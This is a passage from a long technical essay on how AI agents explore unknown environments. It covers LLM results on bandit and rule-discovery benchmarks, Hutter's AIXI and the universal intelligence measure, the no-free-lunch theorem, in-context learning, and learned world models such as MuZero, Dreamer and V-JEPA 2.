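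Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a room with no rewards and no exit. If the agent knows nothing else, it has a 50 percent chance of never getting a reward, and a better algorithm would not improve those odds. An agent that chooses the wrong door cannot learn from the mistake.

Optimism can make exploration more dangerous, because it directs the agent towards whatever it has not tried. If each of 40 untested actions has a 1 percent chance of being fatal, an agent that tries them all has a 33 percent chance of dying.

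An agent can also lose reward by being too cautious. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compares an action that reliably earns a reward of ½ per step with one that may, with an unknown probability ε, lead to a state that earns 1 per step. If ε is zero, the better state is out of reach and every attempt is wasted. By the rule of three, ε could still be 0.3 percent after a thousand failures, which would make it worth continuing in a long enough task. The paper proves that without prior knowledge, no efficient learner can limit its regret to logarithmic growth, the slow rate that is possible when the agent can reach every state.

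Engineers therefore bring in knowledge from outside. They let the agent practise in a simulator, show it demonstrations, or allow only actions it already knows how to undo. The last method is safe if that knowledge is right, but it also rules out useful irreversible actions, such as cutting wood or sending a letter.

### Language models in simple choice problems

A language model has already learned a lot about which actions are dangerous and which are promising. Researchers study whether it also tests what it has not learned, using bandit problems and artificial worlds whose rules could not have been in its training data.

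Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave older models the five-lever problem above, presented as buttons. In more than 60 percent of its 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the best button only a handful of times. Only one of dozens of arrangements worked well. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, instructions to reason before answering, and a table of each button's average, so the model didn't have to keep count.

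Later models often behaved the same way. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 at the least random setting switched options after only about 3 percent of unrewarded choices, even though the two options were equally good. The agents in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had 50 rounds to find out which of two other agents was better to delegate work to. They usually settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one.

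The names of options can also mislead a model. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured regret on a scale from 0, for always making the best choice, to 1, for always making the worst. When the options had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB1. In a clothing task where the names suggested the wrong choice, its regret rose to 0.56. OLMo 3.1, an open model, reached 1.00 when the worst option was called "Highest". Accurate prior knowledge reduces the need to explore, but a model that trusts its assumptions too much may never collect the evidence that they are wrong.

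### Why models stay close to what they have tried

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the highest point of a hidden curve by checking its height at up to 48 places. The curve had several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. A program a few lines long, which spread most of its checks across the whole range and used the rest near the best point, reached 97 percent of the maximum height on average. GPT-5 with minimum reasoning reached 72 percent. In a similar search through a branching tree, GPT-5 reached 63 percent and the simple program reached 96 percent.

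Splitting GPT-5's 48 questions on the tree among four separate runs raised its result to 94 percent. The split added no information, because GPT-5 could have asked the same questions in a single run. But each run had no record of what was tried in the others, which suggests that the record of earlier attempts had been lowering the model's result.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation more directly in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemical and biological experiments, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. The models mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their written reasoning, yet they kept choosing candidates close to those already in the record. Telling them to explore made no difference. A statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty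 of each candidate helped somewhat. When the researchers also removed the raw results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from them only through the tool, the models sought out uncertain candidates about as much as posterior sampling does. This did not reliably improve results, because staying close to a good candidate is a sensible strategy in some of the tasks.

But a harness can make a model do worse by throwing the record away. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 text games with odd hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Kimi K3 did better with complete records of earlier games than with any of the methods that condensed them into lessons, although two of those methods gave Claude Opus 5 higher peak scores than the complete records did. In one run, a lesson drawn from a single failed recipe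 ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. The summaries that helped in JafariRaviz and colleagues' experiments kept every result and pointed out what was missing, so a useful summary for a model that is exploring apparently has to list what hasn't been tried.

### Frontier models in worlds with unfamiliar rules

The strongest recent models can learn a surprising amount by experiment. *ExplorationBench* (2026) gives them a small programming language with a manual that is wrong in many places. For example, an instruction to print 100 prints 127. A model runs its own test programs over four rounds, then has to write 70 new programs without running anything. The table shows the percentage it gets right before exploring and after three separate explorations.

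| Model | Before exploring (best run) | Best run | Average run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4 | 79.0 | 39.7 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 79.0 | 38.7 | 5.7 |

Models that got the same number of turns but saw no results from the environment scored at most 11 percent, so the knowledge came from the experiments. The spread between runs is a serious weakness, because a user who deploys Kimi K3 once may get 79 percent or 5.7 percent.

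Models also seem to do better when they choose their own experiments. When *ExplorationBench* replayed the tests from a model's best run instead of letting it choose, nine of ten models scored lower. Some of that drop may be luck, since it compares one replay with the best of three runs. Still, the result is in some tension with *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which argues that current agents only vary their samples instead of improving a predictive model and using it to choose what to test.

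Running more experiments does not necessarily help models learn hidden rules. In Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026), models must work out which facts about a case determine the right response, under rules that may change partway through. Forcing eight models to test more raised the average number of tests from 34 to 54 but lowered their scores by 2 percentage points. Letting them keep the results of past cases raised their scores by 9.4 points on average. Wang and colleagues infer that the models reason well from good evidence but choose uninformative tests, although they did not measure test quality directly.

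People still seem to explore more widely. In fixed versions of the games in Li and colleagues' study, the best human players varied their successive attempts more than the models did (average similarity of 0.54 against 0.66). After a setback, those players set a personal record on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the models. The best player of each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. But the human figure uses the best of 21 to 30 students for each game, and the top five averaged only 75.1. Averaged over all attempts, Opus 5.5 outscored the best players, 61.0 to 53.5, because it stuck with strategies that worked.

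*Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that training agents specifically to explore improved their later work on household, science and crafting tasks. Another option is to divide the job between a language model and a standard bandit algorithm. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), a language model suggested a short list of promising actions from a very large set, which worked far better than drawing up the list without one. The bandit algorithm could then choose which of these actions to try, making sure that none was dropped after one unlucky trial.

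## The ideal learner for an unknown world and why it cannot be built

An agent in a strange building may not know where it is, whether its next action will work, or what rules the place follows. A problem with all three kinds of uncertainty is called an unknown POMDP, and Russell's unlimited reasoner would solve it again at every moment. To do so, the reasoner would need a list of all the ways the world might work, with a prior probability for each. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a list that covers every world a computer could simulate, and he called the agent that uses it AIXI.

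### One formula for all three hurdles

At each step k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. It lives for m steps. Written with these symbols, the formula that Hutter (2012) gives in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* is

aₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₑₖ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

It is easiest to read from the right:

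- p is a program, which serves as a complete hypothesis about the world. The sum covers every program for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ, where U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In other words, p must turn the agent's actions into exactly these percepts. A program that gets any past percept wrong drops out.
- ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight.
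- rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward still to come.
- The alternating Σ (averaging over percepts) and max (choosing actions) make up an expectimax search to the end of the agent's life.

A program can hold hidden state in variables that it never outputs. A mixture of programs with different outcomes represents chance, and the unknown rules are the program itself.

Suppose a machine has a red button and a blue button, and only three programs are possible. The program lengths in this example are invented, and the real sum has infinitely many terms.

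| Program | Length | Probability at the start | After red pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither button ever pays | 8 bits | 76% | 0 |
| Red pays 1, blue pays nothing | 10 bits | 19% | 80% |
| Red pays 1, blue pays 3 | 12 bits | 5% | 20% |

With n presses left, pressing red every time earns n. If the agent tries blue first, it has an 80 percent chance of earning nothing on that press and going back to red for the other n − 1. It has a 20 percent chance of earning 3 on that press and every later one. The average is 0.8(n − 1) + 0.2 × 3n, or 1.4n − 0.8, which is more than n if n is greater than 2. AIXI therefore tries blue with ten presses left but presses red with one left. Like the agent in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, it explores when doing so raises its expected total reward.

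*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent earns more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. This is a limited kind of optimality, because other agents can do better in particular environments.

### A measure of intelligence without people in it

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weighted average to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent π scores

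Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

summed over all computable environments μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.

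Unlike Russell's definition of general-purpose AI, this one does not mention humans. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment but misses even trivial patterns in others. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

The score rewards sensible choices, which do not always succeed. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "yes or no" about each. Answering "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so "yes" is the intelligent answer for the thirteenth, even if the stranger responds by shooting the player.

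The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a measure based on performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as its justification. The objection has some force, since intelligence-test writers' preference for simple patterns does not prove that the world tends to follow them.

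### Why no computer can run AIXI

To add up the weights, AIXI has to determine which programs eventually output the right percepts. A program that has printed nothing for a year might print the right percept tomorrow or run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine which. The intelligence measure has the same problem, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) approximates it to build a practical test.

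For some incomputable problems, an algorithm can keep revising its answer until it is right, although nobody can tell when that has happened. Hutter put AIXI in this class, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the standard version is not in it. One reason is that actions can tie. In the button example, both choices are worth 2 when exactly two presses are left. If those values are estimated, the preferred button can keep changing as the estimates improve. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. They also change the definition of value for agents that live forever.

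*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also describes AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t units of time per step. Its computing time is of the order t × 2ˡ. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that is about 10³⁰ times t.

A far more modest approximation from 2011 combined a data-compression method with a sampled tree search. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that universal AI theory has not been the main source of modern progress.

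### How a bad prior can ruin the ideal agent

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which here means the choice of U. This choice matters little for pure prediction. Any universal machine can simulate another with a fixed interpreter program, so changing the language adds at most a constant number of mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

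The "dogmatic" prior works like a superstition. A programming language could have a very short program for a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent keeps to the routine, this program makes the same predictions as the ordinary programs, so no observation is evidence against it. The agent could test it by departing from the routine, but that seems too dangerous.

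Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI will then stick to the routine unless the routine's expected reward is below a small share ε of the maximum. If ε is 1 percent, the language only has to make ordinary programs about 7 bits longer. If the task is to predict binary digits and the routine gets one in three right, AIXI would follow it forever, even though tossing a coin would get about half right.

The intelligence measure has the same weakness. An AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum on a test that uses another, and with some languages an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. Nobody would choose these languages on purpose, but researchers have not found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

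Extra exploration helps only partly. An agent called BayesExp eventually performs as well as possible, on average over time, in every computable environment, but it must take actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also get caught in a trap without violating this guarantee, because once trapped it still does as well as any agent could from there.

### An agent outside its own world

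*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can alter how it chooses. It has no hypothesis in which a hammer blow to its processor changes its later decisions. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so they cannot include AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

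The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found that the simplest version can fail to learn even a world where the reward copies the last action, if an adversary picks the actions. The agent might never pick such a sequence itself. Rescaling its predictions to add up to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic environment.

Other researchers use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the device answers at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The paper also solves the grain-of-truth problem, which is to ensure that when several Bayesian agents reason about one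 another, each agent's hypotheses include how the others actually behave.

Agents that predict themselves can also cooperate where doing so would be irrational under ordinary game theory. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) discuss two copies of an agent that play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher score whatever the other copy does. But an agent that is still uncertain what it will do can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it thinks they will choose alike with probability p, cooperating has an expected score of 3p and defecting has an expected score of p + 5(1 − p), so it should cooperate if p is above about 71 percent.

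Causal decision theorists object that one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that real agents are often similar, as when several AI agents run on the same model. A preference for short programs also favors worlds with similar agents, since describing two copies of one agent takes less code than describing two different agents. However, their ideal agents need unlimited computation.

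### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Even with unlimited computation, a learner has to assume something about the world. David Wolpert and William Macready stated this precisely for search problems in 1997. They considered every function that gives each option in a finite set a score from another finite set. A search method tries m different options, choosing each one based on the scores so far. If all the functions are equally likely, any two methods have the same probability of finding any given sequence of m scores. Averaged over all the functions, a method that uses past scores to seek higher ones therefore does no better than one that uses them to seek lower ones.

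Suppose three boxes each contain either 0 or 1, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. If we open the first two and find a 1 in each, two arrangements remain, one with 0 in the third box and one with 1. The open boxes therefore provide no information about the closed one.

Most of the functions the theorem averages over are noise, and the theorem would rule out general intelligence only if the world were like that too. Fewer than one binary string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. But real kitchens resemble one another, and rules that held yesterday usually hold today. A learner that expects such regularities does worse in worlds without them, but it may never encounter such a world. AIXI's prior is one way of assuming regularity, and we can learn only from experience how well any such assumption fits the world.

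### The best program for a given machine

Russell drew a different lesson from the failure of perfect rationality. If an agent cannot calculate the best action in time, asking what it should do at each moment has no useful answer. He proposed bounded optimality instead, where the goal is to find the program that does best on average in a given class of environments, among all the programs the machine can run. At least one such program must exist, because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs.

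Suppose a mug takes 0.4 seconds to fall from a counter. One program grabs at it immediately and catches it half the time. Another needs a full second to calculate a perfect grasp, so it never catches the mug. The first program is better on this machine, but the second would be better on one ten times as fast.

A bounded optimal program also has to decide how to use its limited computing time. In Russell's approach, rational metareasoning, the program performs whichever calculations are expected to improve its decision fastest. A chess player, for example, does not usually study how to punish a bad reply that the opponent is unlikely to make.

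A best program always exists, but it is hard to find because a kilobyte of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different programs. Training a neural network is a partial search of this kind, limited to finding good settings of a fixed network for a chosen class of tasks.

### Priors that come from training

In the conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell argued that nobody can learn reliably from one example without a great deal of prior knowledge. A child who learns what a giraffe is from one drawing already knows a lot about animals. He thought deep-learning systems completely lacked such knowledge, but training on many tasks can supply it.

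In the bent coin example, a developer picks a bias at random, tosses the coin, and trains a network to predict each toss without revealing the bias. The developer repeats this with millions of coins. The penalty for each toss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Among coins that land heads in eight of their first ten tosses, the next toss is heads 75 percent of the time. The network therefore minimises its average penalty by predicting 75 percent, which is the Bayesian answer. Training has stored the prior in the network's weights, and the network updates its predictions as it reads the tosses, without changing those weights. This is called in-context learning.

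In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind tested this theory on prediction and bandit tasks small enough to have known Bayesian solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like those solutions. Genewein and colleagues point out that training on a wide enough range of data could in principle approach even AIXI's universal prior. They describe training on internet text as a limited step in that direction.

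DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent) extended the method to action in 2023. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a transformer in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In many of them, objects turn into other objects when they touch, under rules the agent may not see. The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. On new tasks designed by people, AdA worked out what to do within minutes, about as fast as human players, without changing its weights. However, these tasks took place in the same simulated world, so they do not show that AdA could adapt to a real kitchen.

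It is less clear whether language models learn in context by Bayesian inference. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that they do. They reasoned that a model trained on documents with different hidden topics has to infer the topic to predict the next word, and that examples in a prompt can trigger the same inference. But in 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues found evidence against this. If a Bayesian forecaster gives heads a 75 percent chance, that figure should stay the same on average after it simulates more tosses from its own forecasts, because simulated tosses contain no new evidence. The language models they tested violated this condition.

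Allan Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that whether a trained network behaves like an ideal Bayesian learner can depend on which prior the researcher has in mind. They trained transformers to fit lines to data. After training on few tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian learner whose prior included only those tasks, but after training on many, they behaved like one whose prior covered every possible line, and did better on new tasks.

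Learned priors can also mislead an agent much as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does, as in the test with a bad option called "Highest". A model that predicts text well may also still choose actions badly. Genewein and colleagues suggest adding explicit search and planning to the predictor, but they leave open how far reinforcement learning already teaches models to plan without these additions.

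## Planning inside a learned world model

A planner needs some way to predict what its actions would lead to. A Go program gets its predictions from the rules, and AIXI gets them from every program that fits its experience. An agent that has neither can learn a world model, a predictor of how its environment responds to actions, and plan with that. A robot looking for a mug would use one in a loop:

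1. A neural network, the encoder, compresses the latest camera image and the robot's memory of earlier ones into a short list of numbers called a latent state.
2. A second network predicts the next latent state and the reward for any action the robot might take.
3. By feeding each prediction back in, the robot imagines whole sequences of actions. It can compare them and pick the best, or practise on many of them to improve a policy.
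4. The robot acts.
5. The new image corrects the latent state, and training adjusts the networks to reduce the gap between what they predicted and what happened.

A robot can learn more from each moment by predicting the next image than by copying a demonstrator's action. Zhu notes that an arm's action may consist of only seven numbers, while the next image contains hundreds of thousands.

The compression in step 1 can fail if training rewards only predictability, because the encoder can then produce the same numbers for every image. The second network predicts the next latent state perfectly, but that state contains no information about the kitchen. Researchers call this representation collapse. The main designs differ in how they keep useful information in the latent state.

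### Predicting only what planning needs

DeepMind's MuZero plans using a latent state trained to predict the quantities its search needs. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the reward, the long-run value and the search's choice of move at each of five imagined steps. The latent state does not have to hold enough information to reconstruct the board.

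MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, even though MuZero had to learn the rules that AlphaZero was given. On 57 Atari games, its median margin over random play was about 20 times that of human testers. A version that reused data from earlier play reached about seven times the human margin with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

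A model like this can predict values correctly while misrepresenting almost everything else. For example, if a robot earns a point for fetching any hot drink, its model can treat tea and coffee as identical and still predict every reward, but the robot can't use that model to pick out tea when someone asks for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that as a model has to work for more policies and value functions, fewer models qualify, until only the one with the true dynamics remains.

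MuZero's model is suited to only a narrow set of policies. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest assumption, training with a loss close to MuZero's makes the model's values correct for the policy that collected the data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is poor at judging policies it has not seen. MuZero's learned policy partly avoids this problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

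### Predicting compressed images

The Dreamer programs keep more information because their latent state must be good enough to reconstruct the image. The third version, DreamerV3, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its world model has a memory h, which summarises the past, and a latent state z, which describes the present. At each step, training minimises

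−ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + max(1, D) + 0.1 × max(1, D)

The first three terms penalise the model for failing to reproduce the image x, the reward r and the signal c, which records whether the game continues. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the model's prediction of z from memory alone, p(z | h), with the encoder's distribution for z given both memory and the image, q(z | h, x). These two distributions correspond to the "predict" and "correct" steps of a belief update, and D measures how much the image changed the estimate of z.

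D appears twice because each copy trains a different part. The first trains the predictor to predict the encoder's states. The second, which has a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. Suppose the model predicts that a mug is equally likely to be in either of two cupboards, then sees it in one. D is ln 2, or 0.69, which is below the threshold of 1, so ignoring the mug would not lower the encoder's loss.

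DreamerV3 practises by starting from a recorded moment of the real game and simulating the next 16 steps, drawing each z from the prediction because there is no image to correct it. One network chooses the simulated actions, and another, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow the 16 steps. In the real game, the program acts from its trained policy without planning ahead.

Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including finding diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*. A player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, including wood, an iron pickaxe and finally a diamond, in a new random world each time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Two years later, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave Dreamer 4 a harder version of the task, learning entirely from recordings of people playing.

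| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 100 million steps of its own play, about 58 days of game time | 2,541 hours of human play, none of its own |
| Controls | Simplified block breaking | Ordinary mouse and keyboard |
| Hardware | One graphics processor for nine days | 256 to 1,024 specialised chips |
| Result | Every trained agent found a diamond | Diamonds in 0.7 percent of hour-long games |

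The results measure different things, since a DreamerV3 agent counted if it found even one diamond during training, while Dreamer 4's 0.7 percent is the share of games in which it found one. Still, no earlier agent had found diamonds by learning from recordings alone. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for an agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. Practising in imagination also worked better than copying the human players, especially for the hardest items.

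Dreamer 4 learned about the game mostly from video with no record of the players' actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video included recorded actions, its predictions got 85 percent of the benefit of having actions for every hour on one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit on another. This matters for robots because the internet has plenty of video, but very little of it includes motor commands.

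### Predicting features instead of pixels

A model that reconstructs images has to reproduce details such as the pattern of a tablecloth. *V-JEPA 2*, from Meta, instead predicts only features, the numbers an encoder produces for each patch of video. It trains by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, produces the target features. These targets change slowly, which helps prevent collapse. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the aim as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

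*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports training a model on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The second stage kept the encoder fixed and trained a new network to predict how the arm's movements change the encoder's features. A person gives the planner a picture of the goal. The planner samples hundreds of possible movements, keeps those whose predicted features are closest to the picture's, samples new movements near them, and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out only the first movement of the best plan, and the planner then plans again from a new camera image.

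The researchers tested the model in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The table compares it with Octo, a robot model that they trained to copy demonstrations. Each figure is the percentage of 20 trials that succeeded.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
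| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

V-JEPA 2 also beat Cosmos, which predicts whole video frames. Cosmos took four minutes to evaluate 800 candidates for each movement, while V-JEPA 2 evaluated 8,000 in 16 seconds, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. But V-JEPA 2 needed a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it pictures of the intermediate stages, and they tried several camera positions before settling on one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one movement ahead.

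### Worlds that people can explore

Generating every pixel is slow for planning, but it produces a world that people can enter. DeepMind's Genie 3 creates such worlds from a text description. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, it runs at 24 frames a second and its worlds stay consistent for minutes. Users can change the world with text as they explore it. The Decoder reports that the model uses up to a minute of earlier detail when it generates a frame, compared with 9.6 seconds for Dreamer 4.

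Models of this kind must learn what actions do from video that does not record the actions. Zhu explains that the original Genie inferred a code for each change between frames and learned to predict the next frame from that code. Matching these codes to a real robot's commands is a separate problem.

Genie 4 followed in October 2026 and added sound. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Google made it available only to selected testers. Gemini models plan in the background to keep the world consistent, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), but long sessions still show visible faults.

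A learned world model may look realistic and still be bad for training an agent. In the Dreamer 4 study, a person tried to complete 16 *Minecraft* tasks inside several learned models. The player completed 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model, and 14 in Dreamer 4. After the player placed a few blocks of a wall, Oasis soon filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built, so an agent trained there might learn that it doesn't need to finish a wall. Dreamer 4 also made errors, as items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. The comparison left out Genie 3, which offered only camera movement and a general "interact" button.

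### How small errors grow

Suppose a model's prediction of the next state goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. After t steps, the imagined sequence has departed from the real one with probability at most tε. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the reward at that point is off by at most tε on average. Over a horizon of H steps, the errors add up to at most

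ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2

The model may overestimate the score of the chosen plan by this much and underestimate that of the best plan by the same amount. The chosen plan can therefore score up to εH(H − 1), or roughly εH², below the best one. If ε is 0.1 percent, the loss is at most 0.09 of a possible 10 points over 10 steps and 9.9 of a possible 100 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 999 of a possible 1,000, which rules out almost no loss.

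This is the worst case, and many real errors fade, as when a robot's arm drifts slightly but still ends up against the same wall. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that ε is small everywhere, because a learned model is usually accurate only near its training data. A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted outcomes, and these include actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

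Suppose every available plan is really worth 50 points, and the model's estimates follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking of 10 plans will seem to be worth about 65 points on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 82. Searching longer therefore raises the agent's estimate without getting it a better plan. Schrittwieser and colleagues found a possibly related limit when they tested MuZero with longer searches. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even in searches about 100 times as long as those in training. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

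DreamerV3 limits errors by predicting sequences of only 16 steps, which keeps them close to real situations. It therefore depends heavily on the critic to estimate later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.997, about 95 percent of the total weight falls on rewards after the first 16 steps, so the critic also learns from real sequences. V-JEPA 2 instead limits errors by using a new observation after every movement.

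Another remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data and avoid plans for which their predictions differ widely. If three models predict 8, 8 and 9 points for one plan and 2, 5 and 20 for another, the second has the higher average, but a cautious agent would choose the first. Curiosity methods do the opposite and send the agent where the predictions differ. Comparing predictions doesn't reveal an error, though, if all the models make the same one.

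The most direct way to correct a learned model's errors is to collect fresh data. DreamerV3 keeps playing while its model trains, so if the model predicts a reward that does not exist, the agent tries to collect it, gets nothing, and the model is corrected with the new data. Errors can last much longer when the model wrongly predicts a bad result, because the agent may never try the actions that would reveal the mistake.

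Dreamer 4 could not collect new data, so its designers took other precautions. They kept its policy close to human play, where the model had evidence. They trained its predictions on an ordinary sample of play, because training on successful clips would have made success look too likely. They also added a little noise to the past frames given to the model, so that it would learn to tolerate flaws in its own output.

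### Why a general agent must contain a model

Models can go wrong in many ways, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is general in a particular sense cannot do without one. Anyone who can question such an agent about enough goals can work out the dynamics of its environment from its choices. For these agents, the result rules out the approach of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly.

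An observer can find out how often a robot's grasp succeeds by giving the robot a choice of goals. The robot must make 100 grasps with the same fixed movement, so that it cannot fail on purpose, and it chooses whether to aim for at most k successes or more than k. It signals its choice with its first action, such as pressing one of two buttons. If the grasp works 90 percent of the time, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 70 and "at most k" when k is 99. The observer repeats the question for many values of k, and the value at which the robot switches goals reveals the success rate.

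Richens and colleagues do this for every action and outcome. They assume that the agent achieves any goal with up to n successive parts at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a grasp that works 90 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an estimate within about 4.5 percentage points. The bound shrinks as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can manage long enough goals. The model may still be unreliable for rare events. If the grasp has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the mug, the same agent's estimate can be off by nearly five times that chance.

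The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules and a visible state, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out changes that can't be undone, such as smashing a mug. The agent must also act deterministically. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely, which broke the condition on competence, but the method still worked and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the next step, which can act perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities.

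Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of these restrictions. An agent may randomise as long as δ is below ½, because at ½ it could toss a coin between the two goals every time and reveal nothing. Randomising makes the estimates less precise. For the same grasp and δ = 0.1, with goals of up to 201 parts, the error bound is about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for an agent that does not randomise. Cifuentes also showed that choices between two sequences of events are enough to recover the model, so the agent need not be competent at every possible goal.

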